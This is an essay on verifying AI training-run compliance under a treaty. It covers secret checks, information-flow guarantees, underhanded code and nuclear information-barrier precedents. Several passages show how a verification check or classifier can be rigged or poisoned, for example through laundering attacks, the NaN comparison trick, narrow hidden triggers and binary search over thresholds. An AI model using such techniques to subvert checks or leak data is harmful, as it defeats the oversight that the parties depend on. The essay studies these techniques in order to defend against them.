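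Opening the test after a check can compromise the next check, because the prover now knows the test, but not the finished one, because the prover committed to its transcript before that check began. A verifier with few good tests will therefore want to wait a long time before opening one, perhaps several years. The secret that a probe uncovers may be most valuable in the first few months, so any punishment would come long after the damage. A sealed test therefore protects the prover only if the verifier would face serious consequences when exposed.

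The two sides can also open some of the tests before any of them run, as Bob does with Alice's encrypted programs. Suppose the verifier seals 20 tests, the prover picks 10 at random to open, and the cluster runs the other 10. A single probing test has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection, and two have a 24 per cent chance of both escaping. Only a verifier that wanted the answer very badly would accept an even chance of exposure to learn one bit. However, the verifier loses half its tests each time, and the prover learns what the remaining ones are probably like.

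Opening works best for tests that people can read. An auditor would immediately spot the list with 499 wrong answers, but could not recognize a poisoned classifier from its weights, which look like any others. The classifier's fine-tuning data might not help either. In the shopping experiment, each score was acceptable, and every score ended in 0 or 5, which is how people often round. An auditor who compared the last digits for men and women would see the pattern immediately, but only if it thought to check gender.

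Better tools may make trained models easier to examine. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could securely store a prover's programs until they have better methods for detecting malicious code. A prover could likewise ask for a copy of the verifier's classifier to be kept for later examination, sealed so that neither side can alter it. If the transcript is stored too, however, the verifier may later think of new questions to ask about it, and the agreement should treat each of these as a new check.

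### A neutral reader

Instead of waiting, the two sides can let a person or body they both trust read the secret test in advance and confirm to the prover that it concerns only the agreed rule, without saying how the test works.

Baker and colleagues discuss the related choice between letting states check each other and giving the work to a third party. Provers may more readily believe that a third party is not trying to steal information. But a third party may take longer to set up, may be less effective, and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. These drawbacks matter less if the third party only vets the tests and leaves the rest to the states.

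A neutral reader never has to see the prover's transcript, so a dishonest one could not directly give away the model's design. It could still approve a probing test or show the verifier's tests to the prover, so the verifier would need to trust it with the tests. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer human auditors to limit what they can pass on, and readers could be isolated in the same way until the tests they have seen are no longer in use.

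If the test is a trained model, having a neutral expert read it is not enough, because the expert cannot interpret its weights any better than the prover can. A neutral team could instead train the classifier by taking a public model, writing its own examples of forbidden and permitted documents, and fine-tuning the model on them. The examples would stay secret from the prover, and the verifier would have no chance to poison them. But the team could not use any special knowledge that the verifier did not want to share with it.

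An agreement could also require several classifiers from different sources. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest using several models at once to make manipulation by provers harder, which would also limit a poisoned model's influence. If three classifiers vote on each document and the two unpoisoned ones disagree on 5 per cent of documents, the poisoned one can decide the outcome only for those documents. This assumes that no single government controls two of the three.

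### Testing a check that nobody may read

Trial runs on invented transcripts, which expose crashes in ordinary code, can also help the prover work out what a hidden test checks. If the transcripts are all honest and within the agreed limits but describe very different models, a test for forgeries should pass every one. If the test fails the wide models, it either contains a mistake or checks the models' width.

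This works for hidden code and for trained models, since it only compares inputs with outputs. It also fits the argument for secrecy, because Shavit wants to hide tests that catch forged transcripts, and such a test does not need to treat two honest runs differently.

However, a limited set of examples can miss a narrow trigger. Suppose a test failed only one of about 3.2 million combinations, the one in the leaked document. A random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Adding a transcript with the prover's own settings is risky, because an objection from the prover could confirm the verifier's guess, as it could with the list of forbidden configurations.

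Restricting the inputs works better against narrow triggers. If the approved program never gives the test the width, the layers or anything from which it could calculate them, no trigger can depend on them. Some tests for forgeries, such as repeating a stretch of training, need this information. Both sides could agree on public code for those, and only the tests that can work with less, such as a test on the model's recorded errors, would stay secret.

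The prover's trial runs can also reveal the verifier's secrets. If the prover could choose the transcripts, it could submit a forgery, see whether the hidden test caught it, and revise it until it passed. A neutral party should therefore supply the invented transcripts, all of them honest. The prover should also learn only whether the whole set passed. If it learned which transcripts failed, it could find the limits of the verifier's test by halving, just as the verifier could have found the hidden width.

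## How the prover can review a proposed check

To decide whether to approve the verifier's code, a prover that can read it needs a test of what the whole program does. Looking for suspicious lines is unreliable, because a line that leaks a secret can look like a sanity check, and a fair program may have to read the hidden width.

### The same-answer test

Let *R*(*t*) be the treaty rule's answer for a transcript *t*, either "complies" or "does not comply", and let *V*(*t*) be the verdict of the verifier's code. For every pair of transcripts that could exist, the prover needs

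$$R(t_1) = R(t_2) \;\Rightarrow\; V(t_1) = V(t_2).$$

If the rule gives two runs the same answer, the code must give them the same verdict. The verifier then learns nothing beyond the answer the treaty entitles it to. *V* has to include everything that can come back from the cluster, so an error message or a crash counts as a separate verdict.

A single pair of transcripts can prove that a program fails this test. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and the prover invents two runs:

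| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden width | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Layers | 120 | 30 |
| Weights | 97 billion | 97 billion |
| Training tokens | 34 trillion | 34 trillion |
| Training compute | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |

Both runs comply easily, and a faithful program accepts both. A program with an extra condition that rejects widths above 8,192 accepts run A and rejects run B. Since the two runs used the same compute, the verifier can't attribute the difference to the method of counting compute.

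Pairs of runs with equal compute will not expose a shifted limit, because the program that multiplied every total by 1.07 gives A and B the same result. To detect the shift, the prover needs two runs that differ in compute but lie on the same side of the limit, such as 0.90 and 0.95 × 10²⁶ operations. Both comply, but the program passes the first and fails the second.

The same-answer test protects only the prover. A program that always returns "pass" satisfies the test but is useless to the verifier, who needs *V*(*t*) to match *R*(*t*) for every transcript. Any program whose answers always match *R* also satisfies the test, so an honest verifier loses nothing by accepting it. The two sides may still disagree about the rule itself, for instance whether duplicated operations count towards the total.

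Some checks, such as repeating randomly chosen stretches of training, involve chance, so two genuine, compliant runs may get different verdicts by luck. For these checks, the two sides can require that all such runs have the same, or nearly the same, probability of failing, rather than the same verdict.

### Marking what a program may release

Computer scientists who study *information flow*, or how secret data can affect what a program shows to outsiders, have worked on a similar test. Their strictest standard, *noninterference*, requires that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. No useful compliance check can meet this standard, because its verdict must depend on the transcript. Sabelfeld and Myers note in *A Model for Delimited Information Release* that even a login screen violates it, because a rejected attempt shows that the password is not the one the user tried.

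Sabelfeld and Myers propose a weaker standard, *delimited release*. The programmer marks each expression whose value the program may disclose. One of their examples, rewritten here with `release` as the marker, discloses an average salary:

```
return release(mean(salaries))
```

To meet the standard, a program must give the same public outputs for any two sets of secrets that give every marked expression the same value, provided the public inputs are also the same. This is the same-answer test with the marked expression in place of the treaty rule.

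A dishonest programmer can keep the marked expression and change the data that goes into it:

```
salaries = [salaries[0]] * len(salaries)   # copy the first salary over the rest
return release(mean(salaries))
```

Suppose one employee earns 2 and another earns 3. The unaltered program returns their average, 2.5, whichever employee is listed first. The altered program returns the first employee's salary, 2 or 3. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a *laundering attack*. A reviewer who searched the code for the agreed expression would find it unchanged on the last line. A verifier could similarly alter the list of training steps just before the agreed count.

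The second example is an electronic wallet. A shop's program is allowed to learn whether the wallet holds enough for a purchase. The attack repeats that permitted comparison in a loop, halving the price each time, until it learns the whole balance. This is the same kind of search as the one for the hidden width, but done in a single run. A program that can return only "pass" or "fail" cannot report the balance found by such a loop, so the prover has good reason to insist that a check return nothing else.

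Delimited release is useful because a computer can enforce it. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a checker that reads a program without running it and rejects any program that changes a variable before releasing an expression that uses it. They prove that every program the checker accepts satisfies delimited release.

The checker also rejects some harmless programs. One replaces a secret number with its *parity*, which records whether the number is odd or even, and then releases the result. This discloses less than releasing the marked number would, but the checker rejects the program because of the replacement. The programmer can fix this by marking `parity(h)` instead. The new version is also easier to review, because anyone can see that the program discloses whether the number is odd.

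A prover cannot rely on delimited release alone. If the verifier's programmers write `release(hidden_width(t) > 8192)`, the program meets the standard, because the standard allows the release of any marked expression. Sabelfeld and Myers mention that a separate interface could declare all the marked expressions, but leave this out because it makes no difference to their mathematics. A prover, however, needs the list of marked expressions to come from the agreement, not from the code under review.

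Their definition also compares only runs that finish. A program that hung forever on wide models could therefore meet it, even though a verifier waiting outside the cluster would learn that the model was wide when no result arrived. The same-answer test has to count "no result" as an answer, and the cluster needs a time limit after which it reports a fixed result.

Delimited release also cannot express a choice between checks, because it assumes that the program discloses every marked expression. For example, a treaty might let a verifier check either total compute or pre-training compute, but not both, because the two verdicts together could expose the size of post-training. Sabelfeld and Myers suggest extending delimited release with either-or rules of this kind.

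### Who controls the question

A program can contain the agreed comparison and still leave the verifier free to change what it discloses:

```
limit = verifier_settings["limit"]
return release(total_operations(t) <= limit)
```

In 2001, Zdancewic and Myers introduced *robust declassification*, a property that rules this out. *Declassification* is the deliberate release of secret information. It is robust if an attacker who can alter part of the system learns no more than one who only watches. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic restated the property for program code in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*.

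For a compliance check, let *a* and *b* be any two versions of the input that the verifier controls, here the settings file. The property then requires, for all pairs of transcripts,

$$V_a(t_1) = V_a(t_2) \;\Rightarrow\; V_b(t_1) = V_b(t_2).$$

If the verifier can't tell two runs apart with one settings file, it must not be able to tell them apart with another. The program above fails:

| Limit in the settings file | Run of 0.80 × 10²⁶ | Run of 0.90 × 10²⁶ |
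|---|---|---|
| 1.00 × 10²⁶ | pass | pass |
| 0.85 × 10²⁶ | pass | fail |

Finding the fault takes four runs of the program. *Secure Typed Languages* (2019), lecture notes on the subject, explains that one run can show that a program is incorrect and two can show that it violates noninterference, but showing that declassification isn't robust takes four. The fix here is to write the limit into the approved code.

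The notes also describe how an attacker can misuse a password checker by overwriting the stored password with some other secret, then trying to log in with guesses at that secret. The trusted cluster makes a similar comparison when it matches the prover's files against their hashes. If the verifier could apply that step to the model's settings instead of a whole file, it could test guesses at the settings. The approved program therefore has to fix which files it hashes.

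Robust declassification, unlike delimited release, doesn't limit what a program discloses. A program that always compares the width with 8,192 and takes no input from the verifier is perfectly robust, because nobody can alter what it discloses, but it still reveals the result of the comparison. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands use the example of a card number to show that a rule limiting what a program may disclose, but not who chooses it, can let an attacker collect the whole number. The prover therefore needs delimited release to fix the question and robust declassification to keep the verifier from changing it.

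Myers and colleagues represent a partly trusted program as trusted code with holes, which the attacker may fill with its own code. The attacker's code may not release anything itself. The trusted code may release only data that the attacker could not have changed, and only at points that the attacker's choices do not affect. In an AI check, the jointly reviewed program is the trusted code, and the verifier fills the holes with its settings, classifier weights or secret test questions. A test with secret questions cannot be robust in this sense, because different questions disclose different things about the model.

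Myers and colleagues accept that full robustness is too strict for some systems, such as a shop that sells information and has to let its customers choose what to buy. They add a second marker, `endorse`, for places where the trusted code deliberately accepts an untrusted choice. The lecture notes illustrate this with the game Battleship. A player may fire at any legal square, so the opponent's program checks that the move is legal and then accepts it. The weaker property, *qualified robustness*, treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything. A prover that approves an `endorse` line must therefore be willing to accept every value that the line allows, and should read the check before it more closely than any other part of the program.

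All of this assumes a single attacker. In a treaty, each side distrusts the other, since the verifier could tamper with the settings and the prover could tamper with the transcript. *Decentralized Robustness*, by Chong and Myers, extends the definition to systems whose parties distrust each other.

### From the written rule to the running program

A review starts with a plain-language specification, written before any code. "Training must use no more than 10²⁶ operations" is too vague to program. The specification must define what an operation is, which steps count, how to round, which parts of the transcript the program may read, and every possible output. It supplies the *R* in the same-answer test, so both sides should sign it before the verifier writes the code. Otherwise, the specification is likely to end up describing whatever the code does.

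The code should then be short, and its structure can do some of the reviewer's work:

```
def total_operations(t):             # reads the settings, returns one number
    return sum(operations(step) for step in t.steps)

def verdict(total):                  # never sees the transcript
    return "pass" if total <= 1e26 else "fail"
```

The second function receives only a number, so it cannot test the width. The reviewer can therefore concentrate on whether the first function returns the true total for every model. A rigged version could, for example, add 10²⁶ to the total of any model wider than 8,192, and the output of `verdict` would then leak information about the width.

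The prover can then test the program on invented transcripts, using its own computers, where the verifier can't watch. If the program only counts operations and takes a thousandth of a second per transcript, the prover can try all 3.2 million combinations of width, number of layers and reinforcement learning share from the earlier example in about 54 minutes. It would adjust the number of tokens each time to keep the run within the limit, so every result should be "pass". It can then repeat the test with every run over the limit, which should produce only fails.

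Exhaustive testing soon takes too long. Adding a fourth setting with 1,000 possible values would increase the time from 54 minutes to 37 days on the same processor. The prover then has to test selected pairs of combinations that differ in one setting and assume that the untested combinations contain no problems.

A formal proof covers the combinations that no one tests. If the checker that Sabelfeld and Myers describe accepts a program, the guarantee holds for every input. But their language has little more than assignments, conditions and loops. A proof is probably feasible for a counting program of a few dozen lines. A proof for a program that repeats a stretch of training would have to deal with hardware noise, and nobody can prove much about a classifier with billions of weights. Their proofs also leave out some kinds of leak; Myers and colleagues, for instance, ignore how long a program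 takes to run.

Proof does not settle whether a release is justified either. According to the lecture notes, the justification depends on the application, so a type checker (a tool of this kind) can't be expected to supply it. A computer can confirm that a program discloses only whether the total exceeds 10²⁶, but people have to confirm that the treaty allows this disclosure.

So far the reviewer has examined source code, but chips run machine code, which a program called a *compiler* produces from the source. Whoever runs the compiler could add something to the code. To prevent this, the two sides can use a *reproducible build*, in which each compiles the approved source separately with the same versions of the same tools. The two results should be identical, byte for byte. Details such as the time of compilation can make them differ, so the programmers have to remove those first. The method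 does not protect against a fault in the compiler that both sides use, because the fault would affect both results in the same way.

As a last step before handing over the transcript, the prover uses attestation to check that the loaded program matches its own build, comparing the program's signed hash with the hash of that build. Harack and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliable digital verification usually requires examining the whole stack, meaning every layer of hardware and software beneath the program.

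### Approving an auditor's code

Parts of this procedure are already in use. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) cites a pilot with OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic as evidence that organisations can inspect code together and then run it on private data from several of them. The auditor can write the code, and the data's owner approves it before it accesses anything confidential.

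This kind of approval lets the data owner reject a program but gives it no standard for deciding when to do so. The owner has to work out what the code discloses, compare that with what earlier programs disclosed, and decide whether the auditor needs the information. An owner who is unsure can refuse in a voluntary audit, but under a treaty it needs an agreed specification to justify refusing.

The work of reviewing checks will also grow. Harack notes that developers now mostly give outside evaluators "black box" access, which lets them put questions to a model and read its replies. He expects confidential computing to let auditors go deeper, into the training data, algorithms and weights. Confidential computing gives the prover protection against theft, but a program that can read all of this material can also disclose more of it, so the prover has more code to review.

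In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) describe zero-knowledge audits, in which a developer could publish cryptographic commitments to its data and model and later prove statements about them without revealing either. For example, the developer could prove a model's score on a benchmark.

The prover generates the proof, so it must have the audit program and can run it privately before anyone else sees a result. If the program fails a compliant run, the prover finds out first and can raise the problem. This is an advantage over a cluster that returns the verdict to both sides at once. But the prover must be able to object to the program without mentioning its own run, because withholding a proof can reveal as much as submitting one that fails.

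As with the trusted cluster, the reviewer still has to decide whether the statement is fair. The reviewer also has to check how the program was translated, because a proof system works on a large set of equations that a tool generates from the program, not on the code itself. Someone who read only the public program would miss any extra condition in the equations. Both sides should therefore generate the equations separately and compare them, as they do with a reproducible build.

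Balan and colleagues knew of no implementation that covered the whole process from raw data to a finished model's answers. Existing proofs cover separate stages, and none fully verifies the stage at which developers collect and process the training data. For now, a treaty that relied on such proofs would need another way to check that stage.

### Can people inspect code "down to the byte"?

Harack gives a strong reason for preferring code to human inspectors. People remember what they see, whereas code can be "inspected by all human parties down to the byte" and proved correct for its purpose. The comparison is fair, since nobody can prove what a person will forget. However, a prover can read every byte and still miss what the code does.

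The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative sponsored, tested this with a program for nuclear disarmament. Scott Craver, the engineering professor who founded the contest, described the task and the entries in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016). In the task, two fictional countries have agreed to dismantle warheads. A detector measures the radiation from each warhead, compares the measurements with a reference pattern, and shows the inspector only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write comparison code that normally worked properly but accepted a fake warhead under conditions that the host country could arrange. Short, readable programs scored higher.

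More than 40 entries came in, and about a third used the same trick. When a computer can't work out a result, such as zero divided by zero, it may store a special value called *NaN* ("not a number"). Any test of whether NaN is above or below a number comes out false. A program that returns "no match" if the score is below the threshold, and "match" otherwise, will therefore report a match when the score is NaN.

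A check could leak information through the same quirk. Suppose it averages a value over the reinforcement learning steps of a training run and passes the run if the average is below a limit. If the developer used no reinforcement learning, the average is zero divided by zero. The comparison is then false and the run fails, although no line of the program tests for the training method.

Two other entries each depended on a single missing character in a line that looks like a careful precaution. One contestant left the first letter off `isinf`, which tests whether a number is infinite, and so called `sinf`, which calculates a sine. Another left out an ampersand, so the function that was supposed to report errors changed only its own copy of the error flag.

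Linus Åkesson won with about 60 lines of code. One file in his program defined the number type as eight bytes long, but a second file used the definition in C's standard mathematics library, where the same name meant a four-byte type. The second file therefore read each number as two four-byte numbers, so it covered only the first half of the measurements. The error also compressed their values, so that 10 and 1,000 came out close together. A cheating country could remove most of the fissile material, add something that gave off strong radiation in the second half of the range, and still get a "yes".

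Craver remarked that a reader who missed the confusion over the number type would find nothing suspicious in the rest of the code. Åkesson's fault lay in the relation between two files, each of which looked normal. A reproducible build would have copied the fault exactly, and an attestation would have confirmed that the approved program was running. A test with the right fake could have exposed the fault. The agreed rule required a "no" for both an ordinary fake and Åkesson's special one, but his program returned "yes" for the special one.

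A few entries went wrong only under certain conditions. One did so if somebody adjusted the computer's clock during the measurement, another if the number of available processors changed, and a third after it had run several times. Inspection experts told Craver that they could not rule out such tampering, because somebody has physical custody of the machine. The same-answer test assumes that a verdict depends only on the transcript, so the cluster has to start every check from the same state, and the prover has to test the program in that state.

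In the contest, the host country was cheating the inspector and could choose the warhead, so Åkesson's flaw could stay dormant until the host presented a fake built to trigger it. A verifier trying to cheat a prover is in a weaker position because it does not control the transcript. A flaw meant to reveal the hidden width has to respond to widths that developers really use, and to gain a full bit, it must respond to half of them. If the prover tries such a program on ten random widths, the chance that all ten get the same verdict is 1 in 512.

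That advantage disappears when the verifier only wants to confirm a guess. A flaw that responds to only one combination of settings is as hard to spot as Åkesson's. Tests are also most likely to miss the flaws that are hardest to find by reading the code.

When the Nuclear Threat Initiative announced the winner, it said there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms control code and no consensus on how to develop trusted software. Inspectors did have established ways to gain confidence in hardware, including choosing equipment at random and taking it apart to see how it worked.

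## How nuclear and chemical inspections fixed their measurements in advance

Inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites have had to ask narrow questions about secret objects for more than forty years. A detector accurate enough to catch a cheat can also reveal how a weapon or a factory works, so governments have usually settled before the first visit what inspectors may measure, what number they compare the measurement with, and what they are allowed to see. Inspectors could still choose some things, mostly which site or object to check. Arms control texts call the inspected party the *host*, which corresponds to the prover in a check on a training run.

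### A uranium monitor with three answers

A plant that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or, if it enriches the uranium further, material for bombs. In 1980, six countries with the technology began working with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, to find a way to inspect such plants without revealing the centrifuge design. The inspectors needed to know only whether the uranium was low-enriched, as fuel is.

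*Information Barriers*, by Close, MacArthur and Nicholas, describes the instrument that followed, the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor. Inspectors used it on pipes outside the centrifuge area during a limited number of unannounced visits. It indicated that low-enriched uranium was "confirmed" or "not confirmed", or that the pipe was empty. At the plant it ran in "hide" mode, which showed no enrichment figure. Inspectors used a password-protected "show" mode, which displayed everything, for calibration and training elsewhere.

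The protection was weak by later standards. An inspector could switch on the analyser's own screen during a measurement, and the equipment had no shielding against stray signals. But the IAEA approved the monitor for real inspections, and the only buttons that worked on the analyser were the screen controls, so an inspector at the plant could change little.

### Three questions about plutonium

Weapons plutonium is a harder case, because almost any useful measurement of a weapon component is classified. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem through the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments wanted to place surplus plutonium from weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring, in some cases before melting it down into a shape that revealed nothing about the weapons' design. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbade them to help other countries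 acquire nuclear weapons, so they could not let the IAEA learn the designs.

The first safeguard was to limit what inspectors would confirm. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, recalls four possible levels of checking in *The Trilateral Initiative*. At the higher levels, inspectors would have confirmed that an object was a warhead or a particular warhead component. The three parties settled for confirming only that a container held weapons-type plutonium, not that it came from a warhead.

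They then looked for a technique that could measure freely without being able to extract anything classified, and found none. So they let accurate instruments take the classified readings and put an *information barrier* around them. This is a combination of equipment and procedures that lets only an agreed, unclassified result out. The result concerns an *attribute*, a property of the object that both sides have agreed to test. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list the three attributes of the Trilateral Initiative:

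- The object contains plutonium.
- Its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1.
- Its mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 are two forms of plutonium, and weapons designers want mostly plutonium-239. A gamma-ray detector measures the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. A neutron counter measures the mass of plutonium-240, which emits neutrons steadily. The computer needs both measurements to work out the total mass of plutonium. Suppose the counter finds 60 grams of plutonium-240 in a component and the ratio is 0.06. The component then holds 60 ÷ 0.06 = 1,000 grams of plutonium-239, or 1,060 grams of the two together.

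| Attribute | Value inside the barrier | Agreed threshold | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | yes | yes | green light |
| Plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | 0.06 | below 0.1 | green light |
| Mass of plutonium | 1,060 grams | above 500 grams | green light |

The figures 0.06 and 1,060 stay inside the information barrier. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, a paper for the Initiative's progress report, explains that comparing a classified result with an unclassified threshold produces an unclassified answer. This is true only if the threshold is fixed. An inspector who could reset it eight times would find the mass by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, just as a verifier could find the hidden width.

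The ratio of 0.1 was a good threshold because both sides already knew that weapons plutonium would meet it. Shea notes that plutonium in American and Russian weapons contains at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. A green light therefore gave the IAEA no new information about either country's weapons, but it did rule out plutonium from ordinary power reactors. A threshold of 0.06 would have revealed something about how the host had run its reactors, because plutonium-240 builds up the longer fuel stays in them.

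### Why the mass threshold was hard to set

Langner and colleagues wrote in 2001 that the parties had not yet defined the mass threshold, and that it would probably differ between inventories. Shea describes the threshold as an agreed minimum for each facility.

The amount of plutonium in a weapon component is a design secret. If the threshold for a green light is far below the true amount, the host can put a small piece of plutonium in the container and keep the rest. If it is close to the true amount, the inspector learns the secret to within a narrow margin. The host also agrees only to a threshold that all its items exceed, to avoid red lights. The inspector therefore learns most of what the threshold can reveal while it is being negotiated, and the later green lights only confirm it.

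Setting a separate threshold for each facility suits hosts whose stores differ, but the inspector can compare facilities. If the same type of component passes a 500-gram threshold in one store and a 1,500-gram threshold in another, the inspector can infer that the 1,500-gram minimum applies in both. A store with a mixture of components protects its host better, because the threshold has to be below the lightest component's mass, so the inspector learns little about the others.

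Before researchers could use even a round detection threshold of 500 grams of uranium-235, an American official had to approve it under the Atomic Energy Act. The ruling, in the Office of Health, Safety and Security's *Declassification Determination*, left measurements of real weapon components classified.

The list of attributes also varied between systems. White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, describes a demonstration for Russian visitors at Los Alamos in August 2000, in which American scientists measured an actual US weapon component behind a barrier. They tested six attributes, with a mass threshold of 500 grams. The three new ones were the time since chemists had purified the plutonium, the absence of plutonium oxide, and symmetry to within 15 per cent. MacArthur et al. (2001) specified a system with four attributes, including whether the plutonium was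 metal. Adding even two or three attributes can reveal more about a weapon, because age and symmetry are more informative than the presence of plutonium. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that attributes have to describe real warheads to be useful, and so may be sensitive themselves.

### Protecting the host and convincing the inspector

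According to MacArthur's *Information Barriers*, an information barrier must stop classified information from getting out and give the inspector confidence that the indicator lights really depend on the measurements. The second requirement is hard to meet because the barrier hides the evidence that would normally show an instrument is working. An inspector who sees only a green light can't rule out that the host wired it to a battery so that it stays on whatever the instrument measures.

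Langner and colleagues describe how the planned Trilateral instrument, called AVNG, would satisfy both sides. It stores its programs in memory that nobody can rewrite and its readings in memory that loses everything when the power goes off. Its only controls are simple switches that start one of four operations: a gamma-ray calibration, a background reading, a test with a known neutron source, or a real measurement. Opening the cabinet during a secret measurement cuts the power. An inspector can therefore choose when to run an agreed test but cannot write a new one.

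The instrument also has an open mode, in which inspectors can see all the raw data from unclassified plutonium. In secure mode they see only the lights. The measuring equipment receives no signal indicating which mode is on, so it can't give true readings in one mode and false readings in the other. Trial runs on invented transcripts would serve the same purpose in a check on a training run.

The barrier also made faults hard to find. Two American prototypes developed intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, where no diagnostic messages could get out, and the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested a private display that would show error codes to the host alone, connected so that the host could read the codes but not send anything back. This is better than reporting every fault as a failure, because the host learns what went wrong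 and the inspector learns nothing extra, though the inspector still has to trust that the connection works only one way.

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a way to settle which side examines the measuring machine last, since both want to. The two sides design the machine together, and neither supplies parts that the other cannot inspect. The host then approves several identical copies. The inspectors pick one at random for the inspection and take another home to dismantle. If the host tampered with one copy, it would benefit only if the inspectors chose that copy for the measurement, and they might instead take it home and find the tampering.

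Either side can veto the design, and therefore any later change to it. MacArthur and colleagues add that most arms agreements are reciprocal. The two sides take turns as host and inspector, which discourages both from abusing their position.

Simplicity matters as much as procedure. A later American system, built between 2005 and 2008, used commercial software because many people had already tested it and buyers could pick copies off the shelf at random. White reports that the commercial software made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate. The system booted a version of Windows from a disc image of about 400 megabytes, whereas each computer in the 2000 demonstration ran from an image that fit on a floppy disk.

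None of these systems ever checked a weapon under an agreement. The Trilateral parties were close to settling on a model verification agreement in November 2001, but governments had changed in both countries, and in Shea's words the new ones decided to "call it a success, and walk away". According to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, an account from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, he counted the authentication of instruments among the unresolved issues. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still be the basis for a new one.

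Russia built the AVNG from a joint design and demonstrated it at Sarov in 2009. It checked the three original attributes and was approved for use at the Russian site. *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* describes a simpler American instrument, which British and American teams used in a 2011 exercise and tested in 2013 and 2014. In full barrier mode, this instrument shows only whether the mass of plutonium is above a threshold.

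### Comparing one warhead with another

A list of attributes cannot prove that an object is a warhead, because anything with enough of the right plutonium will pass. Inspectors can instead measure a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, then check whether each new object matches that measurement, called a *template*. A match to a template is harder to fake than a few attributes, and a template needs no threshold for mass or age.

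Comparing warheads to a reference works only if the reference is real, since a fake reference would make every matching fake look genuine. The 2017 paper on nuclear resonance fluorescence suggests that inspectors could visit a launch site unannounced and pick a random warhead from a missile on active duty. They would then have a lot of freedom to choose the reference warhead, but still could not choose what to measure about it.

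A template is still a complete record of a secret object, and some machine has to store it and make the comparison. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording either. A paper in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop of nuclear materials specialists, explains the idea with marbles:

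1. Alice has two cups, each with the same number of marbles, and wants to prove that they match without telling Bob the number. Call it *X*.
2. She prepares two buckets in private, each with 100 − *X* marbles.
3. Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket.
4. Alice pours, and Bob counts 100 marbles in each bucket.

If Alice is honest, Bob always counts 100, so he learns nothing about *X*. If the cups differ, Alice can prepare the buckets so that each total is 100, but there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob pairs the cups and buckets the other way and exposes her. If she cheats, her chance of going undetected after five rounds is about 3 per cent.

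In the warhead version, neutrons pass through the object onto an array of detectors. The host loads each detector beforehand with the exact number of counts that a genuine warhead would block. If the warhead is genuine, every detector should then show the same total, as if no object had been there, apart from some random variation. That variation follows the same statistical pattern whatever the warhead looks like, so it doesn't reveal the design either.

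*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of this approach on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. The team used seven detectors that record neutrons as visible bubbles in a gel, which avoids electronics that either side could tamper with. The expected total was 1,191 bubbles per detector. They measured one pattern that matched the reference and four that did not. The method could pass matching items without revealing their layout to the inspector, and could detect items that differed significantly. The experiment used one angle and one neutron energy, and nobody has run the protocol on a warhead.

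The two sides agree beforehand on the expected count, the statistical test and what counts as a significant difference. The inspector still chooses the angle, the neutron energy and which set of detectors goes with which object, and can repeat the test. These choices reveal none of an honest host's secrets, because the true answer is "identical" at every angle and energy. But a verifier with that much freedom over a training run could find the hidden width.

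The inspector also needs to be free to choose the angle, since a host who knew it in advance could build a fake that looked right from that side only. Philippe and colleagues calculate that if ten objects go through a test that misses 10 per cent of fakes, the best cheating strategy would escape detection 19 per cent of the time, and repeating the test lowers that figure.

The protection fails if the host cheats, because a mismatched object leaves a partial image of itself on the detectors. This deters cheating, but a technician who set out the wrong detectors by mistake would also expose secrets about a genuine warhead. The 2014 workshop paper says the system may need a fail-safe against this.

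*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype that tracks declared warheads with cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. Its programmers tested it in a simulation, and it would still need physical inspections to connect the records with real objects.

### How much an inspector learns

Macdonald and Kemp's measure allows a host to compare these designs. It splits what the inspector learns, on average, into two parts:

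$$\text{learning} = I(\Theta; X) + D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}}(X) \,\|\, p_0(X)\big).$$

Here Θ is the secret property, *X* is what the inspector sees, *p*ₜᵣᵤₑ is how often each result really occurs, and *p*₀ is how often the inspector expected it to occur. The term *I*, natural learning, depends on how closely the results follow the secret. It is the minimum that the host can calculate. The term *D*, corrective learning, measures how far the results differ from what the inspector expected.

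If every item in a store passes the mass test, the light is always green, so it cannot distinguish one item from another and natural learning is zero. Corrective learning is also close to zero if the inspector expected green. If the threshold instead falls in the middle of the host's stock, so that half the items pass, natural learning is a full bit per item, because the lights sort the stock into two kinds of design. Agreeing on a threshold that every item will pass is therefore a host's most important protection.

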